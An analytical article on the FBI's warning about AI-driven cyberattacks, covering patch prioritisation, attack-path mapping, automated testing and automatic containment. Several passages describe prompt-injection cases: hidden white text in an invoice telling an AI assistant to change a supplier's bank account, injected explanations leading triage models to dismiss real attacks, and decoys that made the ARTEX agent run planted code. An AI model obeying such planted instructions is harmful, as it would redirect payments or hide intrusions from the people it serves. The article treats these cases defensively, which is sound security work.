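US federal agencies have already been told to look beyond severity. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which combines and updates two older directives. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in Internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The second, from 2021, required agencies to fix the flaws in the KEV catalogue by set deadlines, but those that missed them faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

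Under the new directive, an agency has to answer four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected machine from the public Internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- Would they gain total or only partial control?

The answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each.

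| Affected machine and attack | In KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Internet-facing, not automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
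| Internal, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

The forensic check is included because patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines change with the circumstances. For example, if an agency takes a machine off the Internet, the deadline for an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue moves from three days to 60.

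Attack agents could instead shorten deadlines. If they can reliably exploit flaws that a fixed script can't, more flaws would count as automatable. That would cut the deadline from 14 days to three for an Internet-facing machine with an uncatalogued flaw that gives total control.

The directive matches only part of the FBI's advice. Agencies have to consider whether an attacker can reach a machine and how much of it they could control, but none of the four questions asks which other systems the attacker could reach from there. Suppose an internal server holds the passwords to every other system and has an uncatalogued flaw that gives total control but is hard to exploit automatically. Under the directive, the agency can leave the flaw until the next major upgrade, whereas the FBI's advice would put it near the top of the list.

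In its alert of 30 November, CISA says the frameworks increase "the variety of attack paths pursued", but it refers readers to BOD 26-04 for help with priorities. An organization that wants to follow both agencies will have to add the information about attack paths itself.

### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

Agencies had to start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026, two days after the PSA. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, made its matching rules mandatory by the same date. Other organizations do not have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to take similar steps.

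The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objects that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalogue. The objection about uncatalogued flaws is only partly fair, since some of them have deadlines of three or 14 days.

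Wiley also warns that agencies may struggle to find out whether a flaw is automatable or how much control it gives an attacker. According to Garrity's figures, as of June CISA had published those two ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs, so agencies had to assess the rest themselves or buy the ratings from a company like his.

Organizations may not finish even a short list of repairs. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so the main obstacle can't be uncertainty about which ones matter. Setting better priorities won't help much if nobody has time to make the repairs, unless it also identifies a few repairs that make many others unnecessary.

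### How attack-path analysis works

Attack-path analysis is meant to find such repairs. The software maps how an organization's machines, accounts and permissions connect, then looks for routes from an attacker's possible entry points to the most important systems. Defenders can prioritize the weaknesses that many routes share, even if they look minor on their own.

Suppose an attacker wants a company's payroll database, and one path to it has three minor weaknesses. To use invented numbers, the attacker has a 0.6 chance of getting in through an old supplier portal, a 0.7 chance of then finding a usable password, and a 0.5 chance of using it to take over an account with too many permissions. All three steps have to work, so the chance of reaching the database is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

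Now suppose there are five such paths with nothing in common. Each fails with probability 0.79, so all five fail with probability 0.79⁵, or about 0.31. An agent that can try all five therefore has a success probability of about 0.69, compared with 0.21 for an intruder with time for only one.

Real paths usually overlap, which makes the 0.69 wrong. If all five end at the same account, failing to take over that account blocks all of them. The attacker has about a 0.93 chance of completing the first two steps on at least one path but only a 0.5 chance of then taking over the account, so the overall chance of success is about 0.47.

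| Situation in the example | Chance of reaching the database |
|---|---|
| One path | 0.21 |
| Five paths with nothing in common | 0.69 |
| Five paths that share the last step | 0.47 |
| The same five, after the company fixes one weakness that isn't shared | 0.44 |
| The same five, after the company removes the shared step | 0 |

Because the paths overlap, the company can close all five at once by removing the account's unnecessary permissions. Fixing one of the ten other weaknesses hardly changes the result.

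Suppose the company also has a flaw with a score of 9.8 on an isolated test machine that holds nothing valuable. It comes first on a severity list, but fixing it leaves the attacker's chance of reaching the database at 0.47. If a technician occasionally connects the machine to the office network to copy files, however, it isn't really isolated and may be part of a sixth path.

### How far to trust the map

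A missing path can undo the benefit of mapping. If the company in the example overlooked another path with a 0.21 chance of success, attackers would still have that chance after the company fixed the shared account. A map can include only the connections the software can detect, so it will miss a forgotten portal unless the inventory of systems is complete. It may also miss routes through suppliers. The attackers in the ConnectWise case used another company's backup service, which a customer's map might have shown as a trusted application or not shown at all.

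Maps also go out of date whenever someone opens an account, changes a permission or connects a new service. Nobody knows the true probability of each step, but the choice of what to fix is often more reliable than the estimated probabilities. If every path goes through one account, restricting that account closes them all, whether the other steps have a 0.2 or a 0.9 chance of success.

The FBI doesn't say how many intrusions organizations prevent by fixing paths first. The reasoning is sound and cases like Wiz's support it, but a company can't reliably estimate the benefit before it pays for the mapping.

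Severity scores are still useful where this context is missing. A small clinic may have no map of its network and nobody to make one. A newly announced flaw has no history of exploitation, and CISA may not have rated it yet, but it often gets a CVSS score early. A team can start with severity, then move a flaw up if it lies on a path to something important, or down if a tested barrier is in the way.

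### Testing the network automatically

The FBI also recommends automated testing, which can show whether the paths on a map work. It says traditional penetration tests often happen only periodically and measure resistance to human-speed attacks. It believes automated tests can find "logical privilege-escalation routes" before attackers do. These routes let an attacker gain more control through the way permissions combine, even if every program works as intended.

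The clearest advantage is more frequent testing. If a company tests once a year and someone creates a dangerous permission on a random day, it stays in place for an average of six months before the next test. With weekly tests, the average is three and a half days. Staff can also repeat a test right after a repair to check that the repair closed the path.

Some evidence suggests that agents are good enough for this. In the 2025 comparison of AI agents and professional testers on a live university network, the researchers' own agent came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid vulnerabilities, but 18% of its submissions were invalid, and the agents had trouble with tasks that required clicking through graphical interfaces. Models have improved a great deal since then, but someone still has to check the findings, and a company that runs such tests every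 week will have many more to check.

Testing can also do damage. Guessing passwords can lock employees out of their accounts, and heavy scanning can crash old servers or industrial equipment. A human tester can stop when a system slows down, but an agent working on many machines at once may disrupt several before anyone notices. Organizations can reduce the risk by testing copies of fragile systems first and limiting the speed of the test.

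Agents can also stray onto other companies' systems, as in Joensen's test of ARTEX. One cause he gives is an old address record that leads to a machine someone else now owns. ARTEX has weak protection against this. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that a code review by Café Security Research found that ARTEX applies its limits on targets only to its own records, not to the commands its agents run. It also skips the approval step for every agent. Anyone using it for legitimate tests would need to enforce the limits from outside, for example with a firewall.

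### When the testing tool is the weak point

A testing tool holds passwords, keys and details of a system's weaknesses, so it is a valuable target itself. The security company NebuSec built decoy services and aimed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX executed code planted by NebuSec in 33 of 36 runs across the first six decoys, in one case within 27 seconds. The code had full control inside the container, a walled-off area of the machine that also held the operator's credentials, but NebuSec didn't show that it could reach the rest of the machine.

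ARTEX was harder to fool with direct commands. NebuSec planted eight sets of written instructions, and the agent downloaded seven but followed none. The successful traps hid the code in routine work, such as loading a backup. Because NebuSec chose the scenarios, 33 out of 36 is not an estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. The tests do show that an intruder already inside a company's network could set a trap for the company's own tester and might steal its credentials.

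Attackers can also tamper with a tool before the defender installs it. Someone has circulated a Docker image of ARTEX with a backdoor that could let an outsider control the machine of anyone who runs it. Avoiding ARTEX isn't enough, because attackers have tampered with ordinary security tools too. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that several versions of Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner, contained software that steals information. Two of them had appeared on the download site Docker Hub on 22 March without a matching release from the project.

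Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that the attackers redirected the label "latest" to a malicious image, so users who asked for the latest version got the attackers' copy. A defender can avoid this by specifying an image's cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the contents, but the fingerprint has to come from a copy known to be clean.

In April, an attacker used stolen credentials from the security company Checkmarx to put malicious images in a trusted collection on Docker Hub. According to WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, the images quietly collected the results of users' scans, encrypted them and sent them out. A thief can use scan results to learn where an organization is weak without attacking it first, so defenders should protect them, and any map of attack paths, as carefully as their passwords.

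## Should containment be automatic?

An organization that closes its most dangerous attack paths will still miss some, so it also needs a way to stop intruders who get in. The FBI wants software to carry out "core containment actions" immediately and staff to review them afterwards. Its examples are revoking stolen credentials so the thief can't use them and isolating affected machines from the rest of the network.

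In many organizations, software raises an alert and a person then decides what to do about it. This protects the organization from the software's mistakes, but it can give a fast attacker time to finish the attack.

### When approval takes longer than the attack

Suppose a security team needs 60 minutes to work out whether an alert is serious, 45 minutes to escalate it to a manager, and 90 minutes to get approval to cut off the affected account. These times are invented but plausible, because the analyst may have other alerts to read and whoever runs the affected system will want to know what might stop working. Containment would begin after 195 minutes. In the fastest cases that Microsoft and the FBI describe, attackers had privileged access in less than 180 minutes.

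| Arrangement in the example | Minutes until containment | Compared with the three-hour mark |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, escalation and approval | 195 | 15 minutes late |
| Triage and escalation, with approval given in advance | 105 | 75 minutes early |
| Triage only, after which the analyst may act alone | 60 | 120 minutes early |
| Software acts by itself | 2 | 178 minutes early |

The comparison understates the company's delay, because it assumes the first alert arrives the moment the attack begins. If the alert comes half an hour later, the full process finishes 45 minutes after the three-hour mark.

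Nearly half of the delay is the wait for approval, so the company could beat the three-hour mark without automating anything if managers decided in advance what analysts may do. But even 60 minutes is far too slow for an agent like the one on Amazon's decoy, which finished in under 13 minutes. The example also assumes that an analyst is at work when the alert arrives. If it arrives at midnight and the first analyst starts at eight, nobody responds for eight hours.

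### Twenty innocent lockouts a day

Automatic containment can lock accounts and machines that aren't under attack. Suppose a company gets 2,000 alerts a day, of which 4 are real attacks. Its detector mistakes 1% of the 1,996 harmless alerts for attacks, and the software locks the account or machine each time, causing about 20 mistaken lockouts a day. Even if the detector catches all four attacks, about 20 of its 24 lockouts are mistakes. If each mistake takes half an hour to sort out, the company loses ten hours of work a day, and much more if one of the machines runs its online shop.

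The result depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of the AI-related alerts reaching security teams were genuine risks. At that rate, 116 of the 2,000 alerts would be real, and the same detector would be right in about 86% of its lockouts, though it would still lock out 19 innocent users or machines.

Vendors often report precision, which is easy to confuse with the 1% in the example. Microsoft says its automatic device isolation maintains 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 isolations are correct. At that precision, a company with four real attacks a day would have one wrong isolation about every 25 days. The detector could wrongly flag only about 0.002% of harmless alerts, roughly 1/500 of the rate in the example. A vendor can reach 99% precision by having the software act only on very strong evidence,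 but then weaker signs of a real attack still have to wait for a person to review them.

### Making mistakes less harmful

The simplest precaution is to automate only what staff can quickly undo. An employee logged out by mistake can log in again, but deleting their account might destroy their files. Microsoft's device isolation ends automatically after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, and staff can end it sooner. But if nobody reviews the case before the time runs out, the machine may rejoin the network with the intruder still on it.

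Organizations can also set a confidence threshold, so that software acts alone only when the evidence is strong. *SecODD* (2026) adapts an idea from self-driving cars, which is to define the conditions in which a machine may act alone. In its hypothetical case, a defensive agent sees mass renaming of files on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server, taking a customer service offline. The renaming was part of a data migration that staff had approved. *SecODD* would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, reduce the agent's authority when information about planned changes is missing, and suspend it after repeated mistakes on the same kind of critical system.

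Requiring two signs helps a lot if they are independent. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, both will flag the same one only 0.01% of the time, which cuts the 20 daily lockouts to one every five days. But if each sign appears in 90% of real attacks, requiring both catches only 81%. Independence is also hard to get. A migration renames thousands of files and writes a lot of data at once, so it could trigger both signs.

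Some systems are too important to isolate automatically. If software mistakenly isolated a domain controller, a server that checks logins across a Windows network, a whole company might be unable to log in. Microsoft has a separate framework for such critical assets. Its new device isolation applies only to workstations, so it wouldn't have stopped the ConnectWise attackers, who signed in to cloud accounts as a backup service.

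Software can also test an action before taking it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes trying each containment measure on a simplified digital copy of the network, to see whether other systems would fail, and attaching a script that reverses the measure. Under the proposal, a person must still approve any configuration change.

These precautions suggest a division like the one below.

| Action | Likely result if the software is wrong | Sensible default |
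|---|---|---|
| End one login session | The user logs in again | Automatic |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person can't work for a while | Automatic, with a time limit |
| Revoke a backup program's key | Backups stop until staff issue a new key | Automatic, once staff have practised the replacement |
| Isolate a domain controller | Many people can't log in | A named person decides |
| Disconnect the computer that controls a pump | A physical process may stop | A named person decides with the plant's operator |

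### What has happened in practice

In one success that Microsoft describes in detail, an employee of QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Microsoft's software took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, and the machine was offline 26 seconds later. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. The 128 seconds start at the first serious alert, but the employee may have opened the file up to 53 minutes earlier. Microsoft also sells the software and chose the case, so it shows what automatic isolation can do when it works well.

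In a case study that Microsoft (2026) published in March, automatic containment blocked thousands of an attacker's attempts to log in and reach other machines, which slowed the attack significantly. But the attacker still held other privileged accounts, and on the fifth day used them to disable security software and send out ransomware. Microsoft credits a further automatic measure, "predictive shielding", with stopping it. Revoking one stolen account is not enough when the attacker has several, so staff have to use the time it gains to find the others.

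Evidence of outages caused by automatic containment is harder to find. The best-known outage caused by security software, in July 2024, began with a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *SecODD* cites it to show that protective software can bring down the services it protects, but notes that it was not a case of mistaken containment. In *Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages*, Alspach (2026) reports that Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, links some of November's outages to organizations' efforts to patch and harden their systems. His warning applies to hurried changes in general, not specifically to automatic containment.

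No one seems to have publicly traced a major outage to software that isolated the wrong machine. This is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, since few companies would announce locking out their own staff.

### Could an attacker trigger lockouts on purpose?

Attackers have long been able to do this in a small way, because anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the login service locks the account. Storm-0940's password guessing may have locked some owners out of their accounts, though the group was presumably trying to get in.

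Automatic containment could let an attacker do more damage. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organization, that under certain conditions an attacker could use Microsoft's automatic defences to disable all of an organization's user accounts. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, a researcher demonstrated this by simulating strong signs of an attack, which disabled accounts including those of administrators. A confidence threshold offers little protection against this because the attacker fakes convincing evidence. Microsoft recommends keeping the automatic defences on and adjusting them for different groups of devices.

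Not every attacker would want a mass lockout. A spy inside a foreign ministry's network would reveal the intrusion by causing one. An extortionist or saboteur might welcome the disruption, especially if it kept administrators out while the attack continued elsewhere.

A company can limit the damage by capping how many accounts the software may disable in an hour before a person has to approve more. With a cap of ten, a forged attack can't lock out a workforce of 2,000. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up with ten forged cases and then log in with a stolen account, so the software should urgently alert someone when it reaches the cap. That person needs an emergency administrator account that the software can't disable.

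People who are locked out will also call the help desk to get their accounts back, and some callers may be impostors. If staff restore access to anyone who sounds convincing, the attacker gets back in.

### Do the FBI and CISA disagree?

CISA's alert seems to give a person the containment role that the FBI gives to software. The alert tells organizations to designate authorized users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. At a company with nobody on duty at night, those actions would have to wait until someone woke the designated person.

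The FBI and CISA agree more than their wording suggests. CISA doesn't advise against automation, and an organization would have to approve and test an action before safely automating it. The FBI limits its advice to core actions. Its sentence on containment makes no exception for essential services, but Leatherman made one when he introduced Countershift. According to Constantin, he said organizations have to decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. The agencies differ in emphasis, with the FBI more concerned about delay and CISA about who has the authority to act.

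CISA also contributes expertise to Countershift, along with the National Security Agency. Caputo lists the campaign's six steps, and Constantin adds detail on the first three:

- Defend at machine speed: decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, cut off attackers who take over an account, and check after a warning that protection covers every affected system.
- Secure machine identities: know what each key can reach and how to shut it off.
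- Secure the software you trust: vet each update before it goes in, and have a fast way to take a bad one out.
- Secure and harness AI: put security controls on AI systems.
- Verify who gets access: watch for attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or vendors, including during account recovery.
- Operate through disruption: prepare workarounds to keep functioning during an attack.

The first step depends on the second and the last. Software can revoke a stolen key within seconds, but a company that doesn't know which programs use that key can't predict what will stop working. A company with a tested workaround can also justify isolating a system on weaker evidence. Otto similarly describes the campaign's focus as the speed of attacks and the problem of containing them without interrupting essential services.

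CISA says more about preparation. It wants organizations to write and regularly rehearse response plans for four situations: an attack through a public-facing system, a hijacked identity, misuse of programs' permissions to use one another's interfaces, and exposed keys or passwords. It also wants teams to practise collecting evidence, such as copies of a machine's disk and memory. Isolating the machine is better for this than switching it off, which generally erases its memory.

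### A water utility at 2 a.m.

Containment is hardest where computers control physical equipment. Harry Thomas, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Frenos, gives an example in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). Someone at a small water utility receives an alert at 2 a.m. and may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water service. A laptop in the billing office is an easy choice. Disconnecting the computer that shows tank levels might stop the attacker, but it would leave the operators unable to see what the plant is doing.

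Physical processes can depend on office systems in ways that few people notice. Paganini (2026) reports in *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* that a hotel in Germany did not receive an emailed chlorine alert during November's Microsoft 365 outage, and 15 guests were poisoned. The hotel was not containing an attack, but a utility that isolated its mail server at night to contain one could block an alarm in the same way.

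Thomas wants federal money for a shared service that watches many small operators' networks day and night. He also wants those operators to be able to call on nearby response teams with industrial experience, and to get help with training and retaining staff who know their own plants. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens makes similar proposals. He adds exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services running during a breach, and detection rules that work in the tools operators already have.

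With shared monitoring, somebody would be awake when the alert arrives, but a remote analyst won't know which pump depends on which computer. The utility has to find that out in advance. For example, staff could disconnect the office network from the control network during a quiet daytime shift, with operators standing by, and note what stops working. If the plant keeps running, the utility can add that connection to a list of those that night staff or software may cut without further approval. This is what CISA's "preapproved and tested" would mean at a water plant, and it answers Thomas's question better than full automation or a phone call to a manager. A utility with only a few IT staff may still need outside help to draw up the list.

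### Why invoices need a person's approval

The PSA recommends more human control over a company's own AI tools. Many of these tools read emails, supplier invoices or customer tickets, which outsiders can write. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text to make the tool do something its owner never authorized.

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read invoices and prepare payments. An attacker sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier. In white text on the white page, the attacker has written that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should update the account number. A clerk who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice, but the assistant also reads the hidden text. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice together as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If the assistant can edit supplier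 records, later payments may also go to the attacker until the real supplier complains.

The FBI says any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be "architecturally barred" from making payments, modifying records or changing system settings without human validation. An architectural bar sits outside the model. The assistant's account has no power to send money, and the payment system waits for a person to approve each payment in a separate program, so an assistant misled by the hidden text can produce only a bad draft. Instructing the assistant never to pay without permission is weaker protection, because it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool.

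The approval has to be a real check, though. The clerk needs to see that the account number differs from the one on file, and should phone the supplier on a number the company already had. Reading only the assistant's summary isn't enough, because the attacker may have influenced that too. A clerk who approves 300 payments in a row will probably stop looking closely.

Recent evidence supports a threshold set outside the model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), language models sorted security alerts in a simulated company network, with instructions to treat every field as untrusted. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. They dismissed more when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields the attackers controlled. A rule that let the model close an alert only when it was very confident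 and the alert's risk score wasn't too high recovered about a third of the dismissed attacks, but attackers who adapted their explanations still got through.

Results were better when a fixed policy first determined which alerts the model could close. The policy sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. In three simulated networks, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and an adaptive attacker failed in all seven attempts. In three new networks, however, the model wrongly dismissed four attacks. The policy limited the harm a misled model could do, but the model could still make mistakes on the alerts it was allowed to close.

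Prompt injection also affects real products. Microsoft found a way to use it against Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a software project's automated workflows. Under specific conditions, the attack gave access to the workflow's secrets.

### Are the two recommendations consistent?

The FBI recommends that software lock suspicious accounts automatically, but that a person approve invoices. Both are the safer default because they limit what a possible attacker can do, and the delays they cause do less harm than a successful attack would. An employee who is wrongly locked out may lose half an hour, while an hour's delay in locking an account can let an intruder take over a network. A supplier can usually wait until morning for its money, but the company may never recover a payment it sent to a thief.

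The two recommendations can conflict when an AI model decides on containment. The model would read logs containing text that attackers write, such as file names and user agents, and disabling an account changes a record or a setting. A person would therefore have to approve the lockout under the PSA's rule for AI tools, but its advice on containment is that the lockout should happen immediately.

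*OpenSec* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to intrusions, warns that attackers could plant prompt injections in malicious files to provoke false containment. It also points out that a model can classify 94% of alerts correctly and still order containment for 97% of them, including those it should have ignored. Models differ in how readily they act. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 ordered containment at the fourth step, before the attacker had moved to another machine, while Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode first.

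A company can satisfy both recommendations by letting fixed rules trigger the lockout. A rule might revoke a machine credential as soon as someone uses it from an unapproved server, regardless of any text in the request. The AI model could gather evidence and suggest further steps, but a person would have to approve anything outside a short list of reversible actions.

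## How did the security press and practitioners respond?

The PSA came out on a Saturday, and the first news reports followed within hours. Most summarized the notice but stressed different parts of it. The Hacker News pointed out that people still direct the attacks and that the FBI gave no count of incidents. Constantin, writing for The Next Web on Sunday, focused on the signs of an attack and automatic containment. CircleID, a news site about Internet infrastructure, gave more space to the advice on prioritizing weaknesses and the caution about blocking IP addresses.

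Skinner wrote for Newsweek's general readers and led with the government targets. She discussed the warning alongside November's outages and a separate scare about encryption. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the Internet company Cloudflare, had warned that advances in AI could threaten today's encryption standards. Three federal bodies replied that recent developments posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The FBI mentioned neither outages nor broken encryption in its account of the attacks, though a reader could easily take all three for one problem. Better encryption does little against an attacker who logs in with a stolen key.

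BleepingComputer, a security news site, covered the PSA on Sunday. AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026), a summary of that coverage, advises organizations to let software shut down compromised accounts "instead of waiting for people". This is only part of the FBI's advice, which also calls for staff to review each case afterwards.

The reports also give different impressions of who the attackers are. CircleID calls them "cybercriminals", while the Indian news agency ANI places the PSA next to the New York Times report about suspected China-linked hackers. The FBI named neither group and used the term "malicious cyber actors", which is broader than "cybercriminals" and includes government spies.

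Coverage of the breaches also varies. Otto (2026) wrote in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* on 1 December that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the nonprofit College Board "have all been linked to" these frameworks. He doesn't say there who made the links or how certain they were. Greig listed the Treasury breach the same day without connecting it to AI, so the link is best treated as reported but unconfirmed.

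### Did the FBI warn of attacks without people?

Several outlets made the attacks sound more automated than the FBI did. In the PSA, the FBI says attackers use AI to "streamline multiple phases" of an intrusion, and calls the wider trend "largely automated". Bloomberg's version, which InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026) relays in Ukrainian, refers to "minimal" human involvement. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) uses the subheading "Without a Human in the Loop", although its opening sentence allows for "limited human involvement".

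| Report | Wording on automation | Compared with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | "Autonomous AI" in the headline, but people "still direct" the tools | Stronger headline, more cautious text |
| Constantin | "Largely automated" in the headline, "every step" in the text | Matching headline, stronger text |
| CircleID | Faster at "nearly every stage" | Close |
| Skinner | "Limited human involvement" | Close |
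| InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg | "Minimal" human involvement | Somewhat stronger |
| Faisal | "Almost entirely on autopilot" | Stronger |

"Minimal" fits the intrusion but not the whole campaign, because people still set it up and choose its targets. "Every step" also goes too far, because the FBI names reconnaissance and data theft as the two ends of a range but doesn't say the software completes everything in between.

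A company that thinks it faces only a program may relax once the program gets stuck. But if a person is operating it, they can change the goal, switch to another model or take over by hand.

### Most of the reaction came before the PSA

The PSA had drawn little outside reaction a day after publication. CircleID and ANI quote no independent expert. Skinner cites Erica Portnoy, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, but Portnoy had given Newsweek her advice earlier. She recommended the usual steps for individuals, such as updating software, using unique passwords and turning on two-factor authentication. The response may have been thin because the FBI published on a weekend.

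Zurier's 2 December article in the trade publication SC Media is the fullest collection of practitioners' views. The five people he quotes were responding to CISA's alert and to Countershift, three days before the PSA appeared. Much of what they said also applies to the PSA, because the advice overlaps. All five work for security companies, so they may gain from some of the measures they recommend.

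### Did the warnings come too late?

Harry Thomas of Frenos, an industrial security company, welcomed the two agencies' efforts but said, "I think we're late." If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth warned in time to act and told what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. Frenos could benefit from the federal spending he also proposes, but it has little to gain from his complaint about timing.

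The dates support him. The ConnectWise attackers began using the backup service's stolen credentials on 15 October. Microsoft published its findings after six days, the FBI issued its FLASH after 29, and the PSA followed after 51. The Vapor Panda attacks that CrowdStrike observed took place within 11 days, and a notice that takes a month would come too late to help the fourth company in a campaign that short.

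In the FBI's defence, it can warn likely victims by private call as well as by public notice, and outsiders seldom hear about the calls. The FBI dated the first misuse of ARTEX to August, but that date reflects what investigators knew by November, and they may have learned it long after the fact. Brett Leatherman of the FBI put some of the responsibility on victims when he introduced Countershift. "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others," he said, according to Constantin. This is a fair point about unreported attacks, but it doesn't explain the three weeks between Microsoft's detailed public report and the FLASH.

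The warnings may still be early for many future victims. Ian Gray, vice president of intelligence at Flashpoint, which sells information about threats, told Otto that criminals are still working out how to run the frameworks. On Russian-language forums, some ask for tutors or offer to work for free to learn, while others look for uncensored models. Gray is watching for hosted services that would run the tools for paying customers, much as ransomware gangs already rent out their software.

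Otto also thinks the warnings came too slowly, and cites the Canadian government's announcement that it might take some websites offline for patching. Canada is a weak example because its own cyber agency had published a bulletin about a month earlier advising organizations to patch Internet-facing systems promptly. The government apparently fell behind on patching despite that advice.

### Warnings as weather forecasts

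John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks the government is doing exactly what it should. He compares it to a weather station because it tells people what kinds of attacks to expect and how to protect themselves. He says some organizations may dislike this because, once they are warned, "they may have to answer for what they did in response."

Unlike CISA's directive to federal agencies, the PSA itself imposes no legal duty, but it does record when the FBI gave its advice. If thieves get in through an open backup console next spring, customers or an insurer could ask why the company still hadn't restricted access months after the FBI recommended it.

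The comparison with a weather station fails because a forecast normally includes a place, a time and some idea of how likely the storm is. The FBI describes the threat and explains how to prepare for it, but gives no probability. A hospital manager choosing between a new login system and another nurse can't tell from the PSA how much risk the login system would remove. This makes it harder to judge afterwards whether the manager chose badly.

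Strand also advises organizations to "staff up now". He expects demand and pay for experienced security professionals to rise sharply over the next few months, and hopes employers will hire more people straight from college. His firm sells the kind of expertise he expects to become scarce, but there are already signs of a shortage. According to the Reuters report that Greig cites, overwhelmed response firms are turning hacking victims away. If pay does rise, small clinics and utilities will probably lose staff first, and graduates will need time to learn the work.

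### Can small operators follow the advice without money?

Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid Security, disagrees with Strand about hiring. He told Zurier that companies can't be expected to counter autonomous attacks "by simply hiring more people". He also said that guidance alone "won't close the gap". He wants the government to pay for defensive automation, especially at critical infrastructure operators with few resources, and to give more organizations access to real-time information about attacks.

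Louis Eichenbaum, ColorTokens' chief technology officer for federal business, makes a similar case for operators with a handful of IT staff, such as the water utility in the previous section. He would spend federal money on shared monitoring and regional response teams.

Both men's companies could benefit from more security spending. Katmor's conflict of interest is more direct because his company works in identity security and he also asks for standards on "continuous identity visibility", meaning an up-to-date view of every account and what it can do. Eichenbaum's proposals for shared services are less closely tied to a single product.

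One answer to them is that free guidance reaches everyone at once, while a funding program can take a long time to set up. Many organizations can act on some of the guidance right away, for instance by switching off a service nobody uses. Funding can also be wasted if the recipient doesn't know which systems matter or has nobody to run the new tools.

This answer works only for the cheaper measures. Automatic containment and automated penetration testing need suitable software and people to deal with the results, which a small operator can't get from a free PDF. The funding proposals are also incomplete, since neither man is quoted on what they would cost or who would qualify. Shared monitoring looks like a better use of limited money because one night shift can serve many small operators, while software bought for each operator would still need someone to run it.

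### Basics before AI products

Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, agrees with CISA that attackers still exploit exposed services, unpatched systems and accounts with too many permissions. He criticizes his own industry for "chasing silver bullets" and for presenting AI tools as the only answer to AI-driven attacks. He argues that buying defensive AI won't make up for neglecting the basics. He would start with least privilege, phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, protection for passwords stored in code, and an end to permanent administrator rights.

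Keeper sells password and privileged-access management tools, so Guccione's alternative to buying AI products still involves buying the kind of product his company makes. However, CISA, which sells no products, recommends much the same measures.

Guccione's argument holds against AI products sold as a cure-all, but not against the FBI's advice to automate containment. Good basic security gives attackers fewer ways in, but some will still find one, and an organization then has to respond within minutes. That requires automation, though fixed rules may be enough without AI.

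Guccione also overstates CISA's position when he says the agency believes such fundamentals "win every time". According to Zorz, CISA says none of its recommended defences is enough on its own.

Florian Roth of Nextron Systems takes the case for basics further with what he calls "defensive minimalism". He wants organizations to reduce what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need to do their jobs. Agents can realistically read the entire history of a company's shared code and old archived copies of its website, so they may find a password that a developer deleted years ago. Roth also says that better detection won't close the gap, which is more persuasive because his company sells detection tools.

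His approach also has a drawback, because most of the features that a security team would like to remove have users, and departments will disagree about which ones they need. The approach is probably easiest to apply to new systems, before anyone relies on the extras.

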